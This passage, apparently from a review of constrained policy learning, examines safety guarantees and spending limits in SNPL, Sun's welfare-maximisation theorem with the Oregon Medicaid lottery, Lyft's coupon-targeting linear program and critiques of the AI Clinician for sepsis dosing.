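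These results depend on knowing the number of false records. The experiments gave the algorithm this number, but a hospital would have to guess it. A higher guess lowers the cap, so fewer good policies pass. The permitted rise is also hard to choose. A rise of 0.1 is nearly half of the old policy's performance of 0.218, and few improvements to an insulin dose would be that large.

### Learning and testing on the same records

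Splitting the data leaves fewer records for both the policy search, which uses only the training set, and the safety test, which uses only the test set. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem at technology companies, where the effects of a change are tiny compared with the noise and there may be thousands of candidate policies. The best policy on one half of the data often looks mediocre on the other half and fails the test. The usual alternative is to test every candidate on all the data and make each test stricter to account for the number of tests, known as a Bonferroni correction. With thousands of candidates, the tests become so strict that few policies pass.

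Safe noisy policy learning (SNPL) uses all the records both to choose a policy and to test its safety, and it limits how much the choice can depend on any one record. For each candidate policy, it computes a lower bound on every "guardrail" outcome, which must not get worse by more than a set amount. It adds random noise to the smallest of these bounds and shortlists the candidate if the result is above a threshold that is also noisy. When the shortlist is full or no candidates remain, it computes the bounds again without noise and returns the shortlisted policy with the best main outcome among those that pass. If none passes, the existing policy stays.

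The noise makes the shortlist stable, in a sense borrowed from research on data privacy: replacing one record changes the probability of any given shortlist by at most a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$. A shortlist that hardly depends on individual records cannot have exploited many of their accidents. The final test can therefore reuse those records if it runs at a slightly stricter error level,

$$\alpha'=(\alpha-\delta)\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{n\epsilon^2}{2}-\epsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{n\ln(2/\delta)}{2}}\Big),$$

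where $\alpha$ is the error rate that the user will accept and $\delta$ is here a small number that the algorithm chooses to make $\alpha'$ as large as possible. Cho and colleagues set $\alpha=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.1/\sqrt n$, which makes $\alpha'$ about 0.08. That is a small price for not having to split the data. The remaining correction only has to cover the shortlist, not the full set of candidates.

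SNPL was tested on a randomised trial of text messages at a large consumer technology company. The company wanted to keep more users without spending too much on delivery. The guardrails were that retention must not fall and that costs must not rise by more than 50%. There were 2,949 candidate policies. The trial had about 1.2 million records, but most had been used to construct the candidates, so the "entire dataset" for SNPL's learning and testing was the remaining 13,000 or so.

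With 12,000 records and finite-sample guarantees, SNPL found a policy it could certify in 99.3% of 300 simulated runs. The best of the alternatives, the Bonferroni correction and three ways of splitting the data, did so in 34%. SNPL's average gain in retention was also 150% higher than the best alternative's, and none of the policies it returned broke a guardrail. However, the simulated runs were resamples of the same 13,000 records, and Cho and colleagues judged the policies against values estimated from data rather than by deploying them.

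The same experiments show that asymptotic guarantees can fail on small datasets. When data splitting relied on these guarantees with 500 records or fewer, up to 44% of the policies it returned broke a guardrail, against a permitted 10%. With finite-sample bounds, none of the policies it returned broke a guardrail, but it seldom found a policy to return.

SNPL can do worse than other methods. In a synthetic example with large effects and 2,500 candidates, it found a policy in 20% of runs, compared with 54% for the Bonferroni correction and 51% for a split that used a quarter of the data for learning. When effects are large, the best policy looks good in every part of the data, so the noise that SNPL adds only makes that policy harder to find.

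It also depends on overlap as much as the older methods do. Cho and colleagues assume that the propensities are known and never fall below a fixed minimum, and one part of their finite-sample bound is inversely proportional to that minimum. The text-message trial assigned its two treatments with equal probability, so the minimum was 1/2. If it had assigned one treatment with a probability of only 1%, that part of the bound would have been fifty times as large.

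## Spending limits in a Medicaid lottery and in ride coupons

Like a limit on hypoglycaemia, a spending limit can be hard to guarantee, because costs aren't always known in advance. A state that widens eligibility for public health insurance doesn't know how many of the newly eligible people will enrol, or how much care they will need. It has to estimate both the cost and the benefit of each possible rule from data. Two studies make such estimates. One uses data from a lottery for Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The other uses logs of ride coupons from Lyft, a US ride-hailing company.

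### When the cost of a rule is an estimate

Economists use empirical welfare maximisation to choose who should be eligible for a programme. The analyst fixes a set of allowed rules, such as all possible income thresholds, and picks the one with the highest estimated benefit. Early versions of the method treated costs as known. *Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints* (Sun, 2021; final version in the *Journal of Econometrics*, 2026) extended it to costs that the analyst has to estimate.

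The aim is still to maximise welfare $V(\pi)$ while keeping the average cost $C(\pi)$ at or below a budget $d$, but each rule $\pi$ now makes a person either eligible or not, with no lottery. The obvious choice is the plug-in rule, which has the highest estimated welfare among the rules whose estimated cost is within the budget.

Sun wants a method to be feasible and welfare-efficient. It is feasible if the probability that it picks a rule over the budget goes to zero as the sample grows. It is welfare-efficient if, for any fixed amount, the probability that it falls short of the best rule within the budget by more than that amount also goes to zero. She wants both properties to hold uniformly, so that one sample size is large enough for every population that might have produced the data. Without uniformity, each population has some sample size that is large enough, but an analyst who doesn't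 know the population can't tell what that size is.

The plug-in rule has neither property. Suppose that covering everyone with an income up to 100% of the poverty line uses up the budget exactly. Covering people between 100% and 120% costs nothing on balance, perhaps because better health lets them work more and pay more tax, and covering people above 120% costs money again. The best threshold is then 120%. If the estimated cost of covering people up to 100% is slightly too low, the plug-in rule sets the threshold a little above 120% and breaks the budget. If the estimate is slightly too high, the rule sets the threshold just below 100%, and everyone between 100% and 120% loses coverage. Each of these errors happens about half the time, however large the sample is. More data shrinks the overspend but not the welfare loss from the lost coverage.

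### Why no method can have both properties

Sun's impossibility theorem states that no other method can do better than the plug-in rule on both counts at once, if the possible populations include one like this. Call it $P_0$. It has two features:

- The best affordable rule spends exactly $d$.
- Every affordable rule with a different cost is worse by more than some fixed amount.

The theorem also requires a sequence of populations $P_n$, one for each sample size $n$, in which every rule that costs exactly $d$ under $P_0$ costs at least $d + K/\sqrt n$ under $P_n$, for some constant $K>0$. Sampling error is also of order $1/\sqrt n$, so $n$ records are not enough to tell $P_n$ from $P_0$ reliably. Formally, if the probability of an event tends to zero under $P_0$ as $n$ grows, it must also tend to zero under $P_n$.

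Suppose a method is both feasible and welfare-efficient under $P_0$. Every affordable rule that doesn't cost exactly $d$ is clearly worse, so the method must pick a rule that does, with probability approaching one. Data from $P_n$ look almost the same as data from $P_0$, so the method must also pick such a rule under $P_n$ with probability approaching one. But all those rules are over budget under $P_n$, so the method exceeds the budget almost every time in a population that the analyst can't rule out. It can avoid this only by keeping spending clearly below the limit, which gives up a fixed amount of welfare under $P_0$.

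Sun cites an estimate by the economists Hendren and Sprung-Keyser that 14 of 133 welfare programmes had a net cost of zero or less, so groups that pay for themselves do exist. The theorem also requires the budget to run out exactly where such a group begins, which would be a coincidence. In a real sample, however, the two points only have to be within sampling error of each other, and estimates of medical costs have a lot of sampling error.

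However, under the theorem, any overspend is a failure, even one of $K/\sqrt n$, though a finance ministry may not mind being over by a few cents per person. Sun proves separately that the chance of a large overspend goes to zero, even for the plug-in rule.

The theorem also depends on excluding randomized rules, which Sun does because real eligibility criteria are deterministic. If the state could cover everyone up to 120% of the poverty line but turn away one applicant in a hundred at random, it would spend 1% less and lose only 1% of the welfare. Slightly cheaper rules would then achieve nearly as much welfare as the best rule, and the state could leave a safety margin in its budget with a small welfare loss that shrinks as the data grow. This works whenever some available rule costs clearly less than the budget. Lotteries for public insurance are unusual, but Oregon held one.

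### A conservative rule and a trade-off rule

Since no method in her setting can have both properties, Sun offers one method for each. The conservative rule considers only policies whose estimated cost is below the budget by a margin:

$$\hat C(\pi)+|c_\alpha|\,\frac{\hat\sigma(\pi)}{\sqrt n}\le d.$$

Here $\hat\sigma(\pi)$ measures how much the estimated costs vary from person to person under the policy, and $c_\alpha$ is a multiplier. For one policy and an error rate of 5%, the multiplier would be 1.64, but Sun's is larger because the margin has to hold for all the policies on the list together. In large samples, the chance of accepting any over-budget policy is at most $\alpha$, but the procedure may also reject the best policy.

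The trade-off rule allows overspending but charges for it:

$$\max_\pi\;\hat V(\pi)-\bar\lambda\,\big(\hat C(\pi)-d\big)_+,$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ is the overspend, or zero if there is none, and $\bar\lambda$ is the welfare that the policymaker would give up to avoid one more dollar of it. This rule is uniformly welfare-efficient. It gives up the limit, and what remains is a bound on the overspend: in large samples, it is at most the extra welfare gained by going over the limit, divided by $\bar\lambda$. The insulin experiments used a penalty of the same general kind for hypoglycaemia, with poor results. It makes more sense for money, because a government can borrow at an interest rate it knows.

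### What the Oregon data could support

In the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment of 2008, the state drew lots to decide which low-income adults could apply for Medicaid. Sun asked whether Oregon could improve health by letting the income threshold, then 138% of the federal poverty line for everyone, vary with the number of children in the household. She measured the benefit as the increase after one year in the share of people who rated their health good or better.

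The lottery provided overlap and unconfoundedness for the people who entered it. Sun still had to estimate the propensities, because the experimenters had adjusted the randomisation for later waves of the survey. The chance of winning depended only on household size and survey wave, so she could estimate a separate probability for every combination of the two. This model cannot be misspecified, because it assumes no functional form. She also used doubly robust estimates for benefits and costs.

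Medicaid spent about 6,000 dollars per adult enrollee in Oregon in 2014, and Sun's constraint caps average spending per enrollee at that figure. It doesn't limit total spending, so a rule that enrolled many more people at 5,000 dollars each would satisfy the constraint and still cost the state a great deal.

Among the 10,135 people in her sample, eligibility raised the share in good health by 4.0 percentage points, with spending 358 dollars per person above the limit. The share rose by 3.1 points among adults without children, with spending 651 dollars over the limit, and by 10.3 points among those with one child, with spending 348 dollars over. Among those with two or more children, it rose by only 1.5 points, but spending was 275 dollars under the limit.

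These cost figures are very uncertain. The standard error of the overall excess is 97 dollars, so even for a single policy with that much uncertainty, the conservative rule would require an estimated cost about 160 dollars below the limit. The most obvious cheap policy is to cover only people with two or more children. Based on Sun's group figures, its estimated cost, averaged over the whole sample, is about 72 dollars below the limit, with a standard error of about 39 dollars. That margin of 1.8 standard errors is barely enough for one policy considered alone, and probably not enough once the multiplier accounts for every policy on the list.

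To test the three methods, Sun treated the 10,135 people as the entire population, so she knew the best affordable rule. That rule raised good health by 3.8 points. She then drew 500 random samples of the same size and applied all three methods to each.

| | Plug-in | Conservative | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples in which the chosen rule was over budget | 35.4% | 8% | 79.6% |
| Samples in which it had less welfare than the best affordable rule | 87.0% | 98.6% | 37.6% |
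| Average welfare loss, as a share of the best affordable | 6% | 60% | −2% |
| Average cost relative to the limit | −$3 | −$57 | +$105 |

The first two rows add up to more than 100% for the plug-in rule, so in at least 22% of samples it was over budget and still did less good than an affordable rule would have. The conservative rule went over budget in only 8% of samples, but it lost more than half of the possible benefit. That 8% is also above the guaranteed limit of 5%, by more than chance would explain in 500 samples. The guarantee is asymptotic, and ten thousand people were evidently not enough for it to hold.

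The trade-off rule also missed its bound. Sun valued the move from poor to good health at 60,000 dollars, which is 0.6 of a healthy year of life at 100,000 dollars a year. The average welfare gain of 2% is then worth about 46 dollars per person, whereas the average overspend was at least 105 dollars. By its own measure, the trade-off rule did worse on average than the best affordable rule, though nobody knows that rule in practice. The overspend is limited, as Sun says. She also considers it consistent with her theorem, but the theorem's bound applies only in large samples, and these averages don't meet it.

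On the actual data, the plug-in rule cut eligibility sharply for adults without children, and its estimated cost was 60 cents under the limit. According to Sun, the conservative rule would keep eligibility below its current level, because costs vary so much between households. The trade-off rule raised the thresholds for families with children and exceeded the limit by an estimated 110 dollars per person. The state could therefore use the same lottery data to justify a smaller programme or a larger one, depending on how willing it is to overspend.

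Even a lottery gives evidence only about the people in it. Nearly 75,000 people took part in the original experiment, but Sun could use only those who answered both surveys. She notes that the results don't carry over directly to the population behind the full experiment. A statewide rule would also apply to people who never entered the lottery, who may enrol less often or need different care.

### Adding a minimum number of people

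Governments often have to reach a certain share of the population as well as stay within a budget. Cerulli studies the two requirements together. The best policy still weighs the average gain $\tau(x)$ against the cost $c(x)$, but with an extra term. It treats a person when

$$\tau(x)-\lambda c(x)+\nu\ge 0,$$

where $\nu$ is the shadow price of the coverage requirement. The bonus $\nu$ is the same for everyone, so it helps cheap people most, and it can bring in people who gain nothing from the treatment or are slightly harmed by it. Agencies that simply rank people by gain per dollar will get this wrong. In Cerulli's simulations, that ranking disagreed with the optimal policy about 15.2% of people when costs varied and the coverage requirement was binding. In the other three scenarios, the two disagreed about 0.2% or fewer.

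The two requirements can also be impossible to meet together. In the example of groups A and B, treating all of A and 40% of B covers 70% of the population and reaches the side-effect limit of 0.11. Covering 80% would raise the side-effect rate to at least 0.14. Cerulli's method checks for this first by adding up the costs of the people with the lowest costs until the coverage requirement is met.

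However, Cerulli assumes that costs are known, so Sun's problem remains, and a coverage requirement makes it worse. Sun's conservative rule stays within the budget by covering fewer people. If a law sets a minimum level of coverage, the state can't go below it and may find that no policy meets both the minimum and the budget.

Dal Torrione, Park and Forastiere (2026), in *Constrained Stochastic Policy Targeting under Heterogeneous Partial Interference*, reverse the problem by looking for the policy that treats the fewest people while reaching a target outcome. They apply the method to a Colombian programme that pays families when their children attend school. Earlier research had found that paying for one child could reduce the attendance of untreated siblings, especially sisters, so a child's outcome depends on who else in the household is treated.

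Like Sun, they tighten the estimated constraint by a margin, and one version widens the margin for policies whose outcomes are harder to estimate. Their policies assign each person a probability of treatment. Their guarantees hold at the actual sample size and limit the expected shortfall from the best policy, with a heavy penalty for missing the target. The basic bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of households, so halving it requires sixteen times as many households. A faster rate requires further conditions.

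Overlap is also harder to satisfy here because it has to hold for the household as a whole. If a trial independently gives each of four siblings the payment with probability one half, each of the 16 possible combinations has a probability of only 1/16. Dal Torrione and colleagues assume that these probabilities are known, as they are in a randomised trial.

### The linear program behind the coupons

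Lyft's coupons differ from the Oregon lottery in that past targeting decided who got them, and each coupon may change the rider's behavior for many weeks. In *Next Best Action*, Ramachandiran, Li and colleagues (2026) model the problem as a CMDP and solve it with a linear program, the method mentioned earlier for small processes with known probabilities. Here the probabilities are unknown, so the team at Lyft estimates them first.

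Each record $i$ shows a rider in state $s_i$ who did or did not get a coupon, along with other recorded facts $z_i$ about past behaviour and the context of the rides. A logistic regression estimates the propensity $\hat\mu(a_i\mid s_i,z_i)$, and the record gets the weight $w_i=1/\hat\mu(a_i\mid s_i,z_i)$. The estimated probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$ is

$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{\text{total weight of records with } s, a \text{ and next state } s'}{\text{total weight of records with } s \text{ and } a}.$$

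The estimated reward $\hat r(s,a)$ is a weighted average of the same kind. If Lyft mostly sent coupons to riders who were about to ride anyway, the few coupons sent to other riders get large weights to correct the imbalance, as long as the recorded facts distinguish the two groups.

The program doesn't search over policies directly. Its unknowns are the frequencies $\zeta(s,a)$, the discounted number of times that a rider is in state $s$ and gets action $a$. Total reward and total cost are both simple sums of these frequencies, which is what makes the problem linear:

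$$\max_{\zeta\ge 0}\;\sum_{s,a}\zeta(s,a)\,\hat r(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a\zeta(s,a)=p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}\hat P(s\mid s',a')\,\zeta(s',a')\quad\text{for every state } s,$$

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{s,a}c(a)\,\zeta(s,a)\le d.$$

The first condition requires visits to a state to equal the riders who start there, with share $p_0(s)$, plus the discounted arrivals from other states. The second condition enforces the budget, where $c(a)$ is the cost of action $a$. The factor $1-\gamma$ turns discounted totals into averages. The policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\zeta(s,a)$ divided by the total frequency for that state. If a state has zero frequency in the solution, riders who reach it get no coupon.

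The same program can include other limits, as long as they are linear in the frequencies. The team lists spending limits for particular groups of customers, caps on how often an action occurs, shared budgets for competing offers, bans on offers to ineligible people, and minimum shares for groups that would otherwise get nothing.

### Shadow prices

Solving a linear program also gives a shadow price for each limit. In the example of groups A and B, the shadow price at the limit of 0.11 is 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67, because all of A is already in treatment and any extra allowance goes to B.

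The price changes in steps. Below a limit of 0.05, the marginal person is in A and the price is 0.30/0.10 = 3. Above 0.20, everyone is in treatment and the price is zero. In any linear program of this kind, the price never increases as the limit rises, so the curve of best values always has the general shape of diminishing returns. Ramachandiran and colleagues find diminishing returns to coupon spending and suggest using the curve to plan budgets, but its shape is weak evidence about how riders behave.

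A manager can use shadow prices to see how much value is lost to each guardrail. For example, the shadow price of a minimum share for some group is the long-run value that Lyft gives up to serve that group. But if the estimates behind the shadow prices are wrong, the prices will be wrong too. If the true side-effect rate in B is 50%, the correct shadow price is 0.20/0.50 = 0.40, but the solver will still return 0.67.

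### The estimated gains

The coupon study used 68 weeks of data from a platform with millions of active riders, with the first 52 weeks for training and the last 16 for evaluation. Each week, the team sorted riders into eight states according to whether they ranked high or low on three measures over the past 28 days: how recently they had ridden, how often, and how much they had spent. "Champions" are high on all three, and "dormant" riders are low on all three. The two actions were coupon and no coupon, and the constraint kept the coupon rate to its historical level.

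By these estimates, a coupon nearly triples the immediate reward from "hibernating" riders, who used to spend a lot but have stopped riding, and hardly changes it for champions. It also more than doubles the chance that a "promising" rider becomes a champion. The optimal policy therefore moves some coupons from the most loyal customers to lapsed big spenders and new riders.

On the held-out weeks, the policy's estimated value was 19% higher than that of past practice and 8% higher than that of a short-sighted rule that maximises the immediate reward. The short-sighted rule was therefore about 10% better than past practice, so more than half of the gain came from better targeting and the rest from planning ahead. The paper gives no confidence intervals for either gain.

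The paper calls this value "lifetime value", but with a weekly discount factor of 0.9, a ride a year from now counts 0.4% as much as a ride today. About 65% of the total weight falls in the first ten weeks. The budget is discounted the same way, so a policy that sent coupons to 3% of riders a week for ten weeks and 8.7% a week after that would satisfy a 5% cap.

### "Auditable by design"

Ramachandiran and colleagues write that every action has a "transparent, causal, and constraint-verifiable rationale", and that the system is therefore "auditable by design". This is partly true. The policy covers only eight states and two actions, so a person can read all of it. Anyone with the estimated probabilities can solve the program again and confirm that the solution satisfies every limit. A ban on certain offers will also hold when the policy is used, because it depends only on the policy.

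The budget is different because spending depends on how many riders end up in each state. Suppose the solution sends coupons only to lapsed riders, and to 20% of them each week. According to the estimates, 10% of active riders lapse each week and 30% of lapsed riders return. In the long run, 25% of riders will be lapsed and 5% of all riders will get a coupon each week, which is exactly the cap. If only 15% really return, because past coupons went to people who were coming back anyway, then 40% of riders will be lapsed and 8% of all riders will get a coupon, and an auditor who re-ran the program with the same estimates would not detect the overspending.

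The program is also a plug-in rule in Sun's sense, since it treats estimates as the truth and leaves no margin for error. When the budget binds, the true cost will exceed the budget about half the time, even if the estimates are unbiased. With millions of riders, the overspend from sampling error would be small, but bias from hidden influences does not shrink as the number of riders grows.

Sun's point about take-up also applies here. The program assigns every coupon the same cost, but a coupon costs Lyft nothing until someone uses it, and champions presumably use theirs more often than dormant riders do. A cap on the number of coupons is therefore only a rough cap on spending. However, a company sees its coupon bill every week and can cut back quickly, whereas the estimated gains are much harder to check.

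The first assumption is overlap, which requires every action to have a positive probability for every combination of state and recorded facts $z$. The paper argues that coverage is strong because the data contain plenty of records for all 16 combinations of state and action, but this is a weaker condition. Suppose there are 100,000 weekly records of hibernating riders, half of whom had recently opened the app, and Lyft sent coupons to a random half of those who had opened it and to none of the others. There would be 25,000 coupon records, all from riders who had opened the app. Among those riders, a coupon raises the chance of a ride from 10% to 30%, and among the others it would raise it from 2% to 3%. The weighted estimates are 30% with a coupon and 6% without, a gain of 24 percentage points, while the true average gain is 10.5 points. The new policy depends only on the state, so it would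 send coupons to both kinds of rider.

An auditor could catch this from the logs by adding up the weights of the coupon records, the same check that exposed the missing records in group B. The total should be roughly the number of records in the state, but here it is 50,000 instead of 100,000. The published estimates don't show this shortfall because the formula for $\hat P$ divides by the total weight. The team also caps the largest 1% of weights, which keeps the estimates stable but reduces the influence of the records where overlap is weakest.

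For the Lyft estimates, correct specification means that the logistic regression matches how Lyft chose who got coupons. The regression may fit poorly if Lyft used a rule with many cut-offs and exceptions. Sun could instead give each type of household its own probability. Her doubly robust estimates also offered some protection if a model was wrong, whereas the Lyft estimates rely on the propensities alone.

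The eight states also have to contain everything about the past that matters for the future. The paper assumes this is approximately true, citing earlier marketing research. One reason to doubt it is that a state summarises 28 days but decisions are weekly, so three of the four weeks that determine next week's state have already happened. Two riders can both count as frequent today, one because of rides last week and the other because of rides that are about to drop out of the 28-day window. The second is much more likely to change state, but the program treats them as identical. Over several weeks, such errors can build up in the predicted frequencies, and so in the gains and the budget.

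The test on 16 later weeks would probably have shown a smaller advantage for the policy if it had merely fitted noise in the training year, or if riders had changed a lot since. But the team estimated the transitions for those weeks with the same weighting and the same recorded facts. If local managers had sent extra coupons whenever they expected a busy week, without recording why, coupons would look too effective in both periods. The team acknowledges that weighting cannot remove this kind of bias.

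The team could have tested part of the model more directly on the held-out weeks. Lyft's existing policy was in force then, so they could have compared the value that the model predicts for that policy with the value riders actually generated. Sixteen weeks cover about 81% of the discounted total. A poor match would have shown that the eight states were too crude, although hidden influences on who got coupons could remain even with a good match. The paper reports no such comparison and no online trial. It presents the 19% and 8% as grounds for choosing a candidate policy, which Lyft could then compare with its existing policy in a randomised test.

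## Sepsis treatment learned from hospital records

Doctors cannot test new treatment policies on patients with sepsis as freely as Lyft can test coupon policies on its riders. They treat sepsis, a severe infection that makes organs fail, with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Too little treatment can leave the organs without enough blood, but excess fluid also harms them, and specialists disagree about the right doses. Intensive care units record these treatment decisions in great detail, so several groups have tried to learn a better dosing policy from the records.

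In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented one such policy, the AI Clinician, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

### From 17,083 admissions to a dosing policy

The training records came from 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston hospital. The team divided up to 72 hours of each patient's records around the onset of sepsis into four-hour blocks, and described each block by 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm grouped similar blocks into 750 states. Each of the 25 actions combines one of five dose levels of fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressor. The reward is 100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards.

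The team estimated the effect of each action by counting how often patients moved from one state to another after each dose. They kept only actions that clinicians took fairly often and dropped any transition that occurred fewer than five times in the data. They then used policy iteration to find the best action for every state. This method computes the long-run value of each state under the current policy, switches to actions with higher values, and repeats until the policy stops changing. The team set no cost limit, so the restriction to common actions was the only safety measure in training.

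The records were spread thinly over 18,750 combinations of 750 states and 25 actions. 80% of the patients, with up to 18 blocks each, supplied at most about 13 records per combination on average. The team had to use these records to estimate the probability of moving to each of the other states.

The team built 500 such policies from different random splits of the data. For each, they used importance weighting and a bootstrap to compute a 95% lower bound on its value in the Boston patients it had not been trained on, and they kept the policy with the highest bound. They wrote that once they had built a few models, a higher value than the clinicians' was "guaranteed" within the accepted risk. Choosing the highest of 500 bounds made this first bound too optimistic, which is the multiple-comparisons problem that the held-out test for insulin avoids. The team then tested the chosen policy on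 79,073 admissions to other American hospitals, which avoids the problem because only one policy was tested. The estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. The AI Clinician would have given less fluid than the doctors and had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

### Twenty-five matching patients

The estimate of 84.5 depends on patients whose doctors happened to treat them as the AI Clinician would have. Doctors gave close to the suggested amount of fluid in about 36% of four-hour blocks. If the blocks were independent, 0.6% of patients would still match after 20 hours.

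The team evaluated a softened policy so that a single mismatch would not give a patient a weight of zero. This policy takes the suggested action 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% over the other 24. All patients then have a positive weight, but the result still depends almost entirely on those whose treatment matches throughout. Each of the other actions has a probability of about 0.0004, so a single mismatch cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400.

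Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), who include three of the AI Clinician's creators, counted such patients in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They learned their own policy from similar Boston records, with 750 states and the same 25 actions. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients in their test data had a nonzero weight. They call this number the effective sample size, but Kish's formula would give a lower one because the 25 weights are unequal.

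Even with equal weights, 25 patients and a death rate of 21% give a 95% margin of error of about 16 percentage points. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 blocks compared with 13 for the whole group, because a short record has fewer chances to depart from the policy. Gottesman and colleagues then tried the deterministic policy closest to current practice, which always picks the doctors' most common action in each state. It matched only 167 patients, so the shortage of matching patients comes mostly from the length of the records and the variety of doses, and only partly from the learned policy being unusual.

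Weighting can also favour a policy that is plainly bad. In one analysis by Gottesman and colleagues, never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed to be the best policy. The only patients whose treatment matches it are those who never needed either, and most of them survive.

Komorowski and colleagues also made an argument that does not use weights. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the suggested ones and rose with the difference, so a graph of mortality against the difference is U-shaped. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph for their own policy, for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats anyone. All three curves were U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. Most dose levels are small compared with the largest doses, so a large difference from almost any suggestion means that the patient got a very large dose.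 Mortality rises with the difference because sicker patients get larger doses and die more often.

The claimed benefit is implausibly large as well. Gottesman and colleagues give a rough conversion from value to mortality,

$$V\approx\gamma^{T}\cdot 100\,(1-2m),$$

where $m$ is the share of patients who die and $T$ is the number of blocks. In the AI Clinician's test data 16.4% of patients died in hospital, which fits the doctors' value of 56.9 if $\gamma^T$ is about 0.85. With the same discount, a value of 84.5 means that almost nobody dies. With no discount at all it means a death rate of about 8%, or half the actual one. Komorowski and colleagues themselves remark that attempts to develop new treatments for sepsis had failed for 10 to 15 years.

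### Severity that nobody recorded

More patients would narrow the margin, but they would not remove the bias from facts that doctors saw but nobody recorded. Suppose that half of the patients in one recorded state are sicker than the records show. A vasopressor lowers their risk of death from 40% to 30%, and lowers the risk of the others from 10% to 5%. Doctors recognise the sicker patients and treat 80% of them, but only 20% of the others. In the records, 25% of treated patients die and 16% of untreated ones, so the drug appears to raise the risk of death even though it lowers it for both groups. The 48 variables reduce this problem because they include many signs of severity. Doctors have to judge whether they remove it, because no statistic computed from the records can show this.

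The way researchers select patients can also introduce bias. To leave out people whose doctors had given up on treatment, Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients who had received vasopressors, had them stopped, and died within 24 hours of the end of the data. They kept patients whose vasopressors were stopped and who lived. This makes stopping vasopressors look safer than it was, although including the patients who died would have caused a different bias.

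Gottesman and colleagues report that standard algorithms tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records were treated aggressively and many died, so the algorithms rated minimal treatment higher, though doctors had hardly ever tried it for patients this sick. The AI Clinician guards against this mistake by recommending only actions that doctors commonly took.

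The way patients are grouped into states is also doubtful. When Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 clusters and reran the same clustering algorithm from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. Most of those recommendations therefore reflected how the algorithm happened to group the patients.

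### Four hazards and a penalty

Four years later, the AI Clinician's creators re-examined its safety in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They asked experts to define decisions that are hazardous whatever the algorithm predicts. The four they settled on cover giving too much and too little of each treatment. Pressures are in millimetres of mercury, and central venous pressure is a rough sign of how full the circulation is.

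| Situation | Hazardous decision | How often doctors made it there |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Highest dose of vasopressor | 2.5% |
| Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Highest dose of fluid | 37.4% |

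They then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, a figure they found by trial and error. The new policy recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, probably to correct low blood pressure that would otherwise have gone untreated.

The number of hazardous decisions fell only slightly. Doctors had made 21,489 of them in 984,269 blocks. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, or 12% fewer than the doctors. Festor and colleagues call the penalties "safety constraints", but a penalty only makes the AI less likely to recommend a hazardous dose, and they prove no limit on how many hazardous decisions remain. A separate check that compared each recommended dose with the patient's actual blood pressure could have blocked all four hazards. Unlike the insulin filter of Kwon and colleagues, it would need no model, only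 the patient's current measurements.

Blocking every such dose might be unwise. Doctors tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high pressure. The records also include some patients at the end of life, though the team tried to exclude them. Unrecorded reasons for treatment decisions therefore distort both the count of harms and the estimate of benefit.

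Festor and colleagues also estimated the policies' values as 99.5 for the original, 90 for the retrained version and 0 for the doctors. If the scale is still the original one, from −100 for death to 100 for survival, a value of 0 would mean that about half of the doctors' patients died. In the 2018 data, 19% of patients had died by 90 days. These figures don't justify concluding that the added safety reduced survival only slightly, and Festor and colleagues did not assess what happened to patients after safe and unsafe decisions.

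### When to start vasopressin

A narrower question is easier to answer from records. Patients in septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, usually get the vasopressor norepinephrine, and doctors may add another, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule for a single decision, whether to start vasopressin in a given hour. They trained it on 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

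The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of those patients, whereas doctors did so in 31%. It would also have started vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose, a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. Patients whose treatment agreed with the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

Having two actions instead of 25 improves overlap, but the rule still differs greatly from practice. A patient's treatment matches the rule throughout only if the patient never gets vasopressin and the rule would never give it, which is true of at most 13% of patients, or if the patient gets it at the hour the rule would choose, which is true of at most 31%. The other patients, at least 56%, were treated differently from the rule. For the odds ratio, Kalimouttou and colleagues compared treatment with the rule hour by hour,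 which uses more of the data. They also ran several checks for hidden confounding, since a doctor who holds back vasopressin may know something that isn't in the records.

Randomised trials give reason for caution about the 2025 study's result. *ABC'S of AI*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, describes the benefit in that study as larger than expected and cites a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04) for vasopressin and similar drugs. The pooled estimate is not directly comparable with the study's result, because the trials mostly tested whether to give the drug, while the learned rule concerns when to give it. An intensive care specialist told CHEST Physician, in *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, that the study does not show that reinforcement learning is better than clinicians at these decisions.

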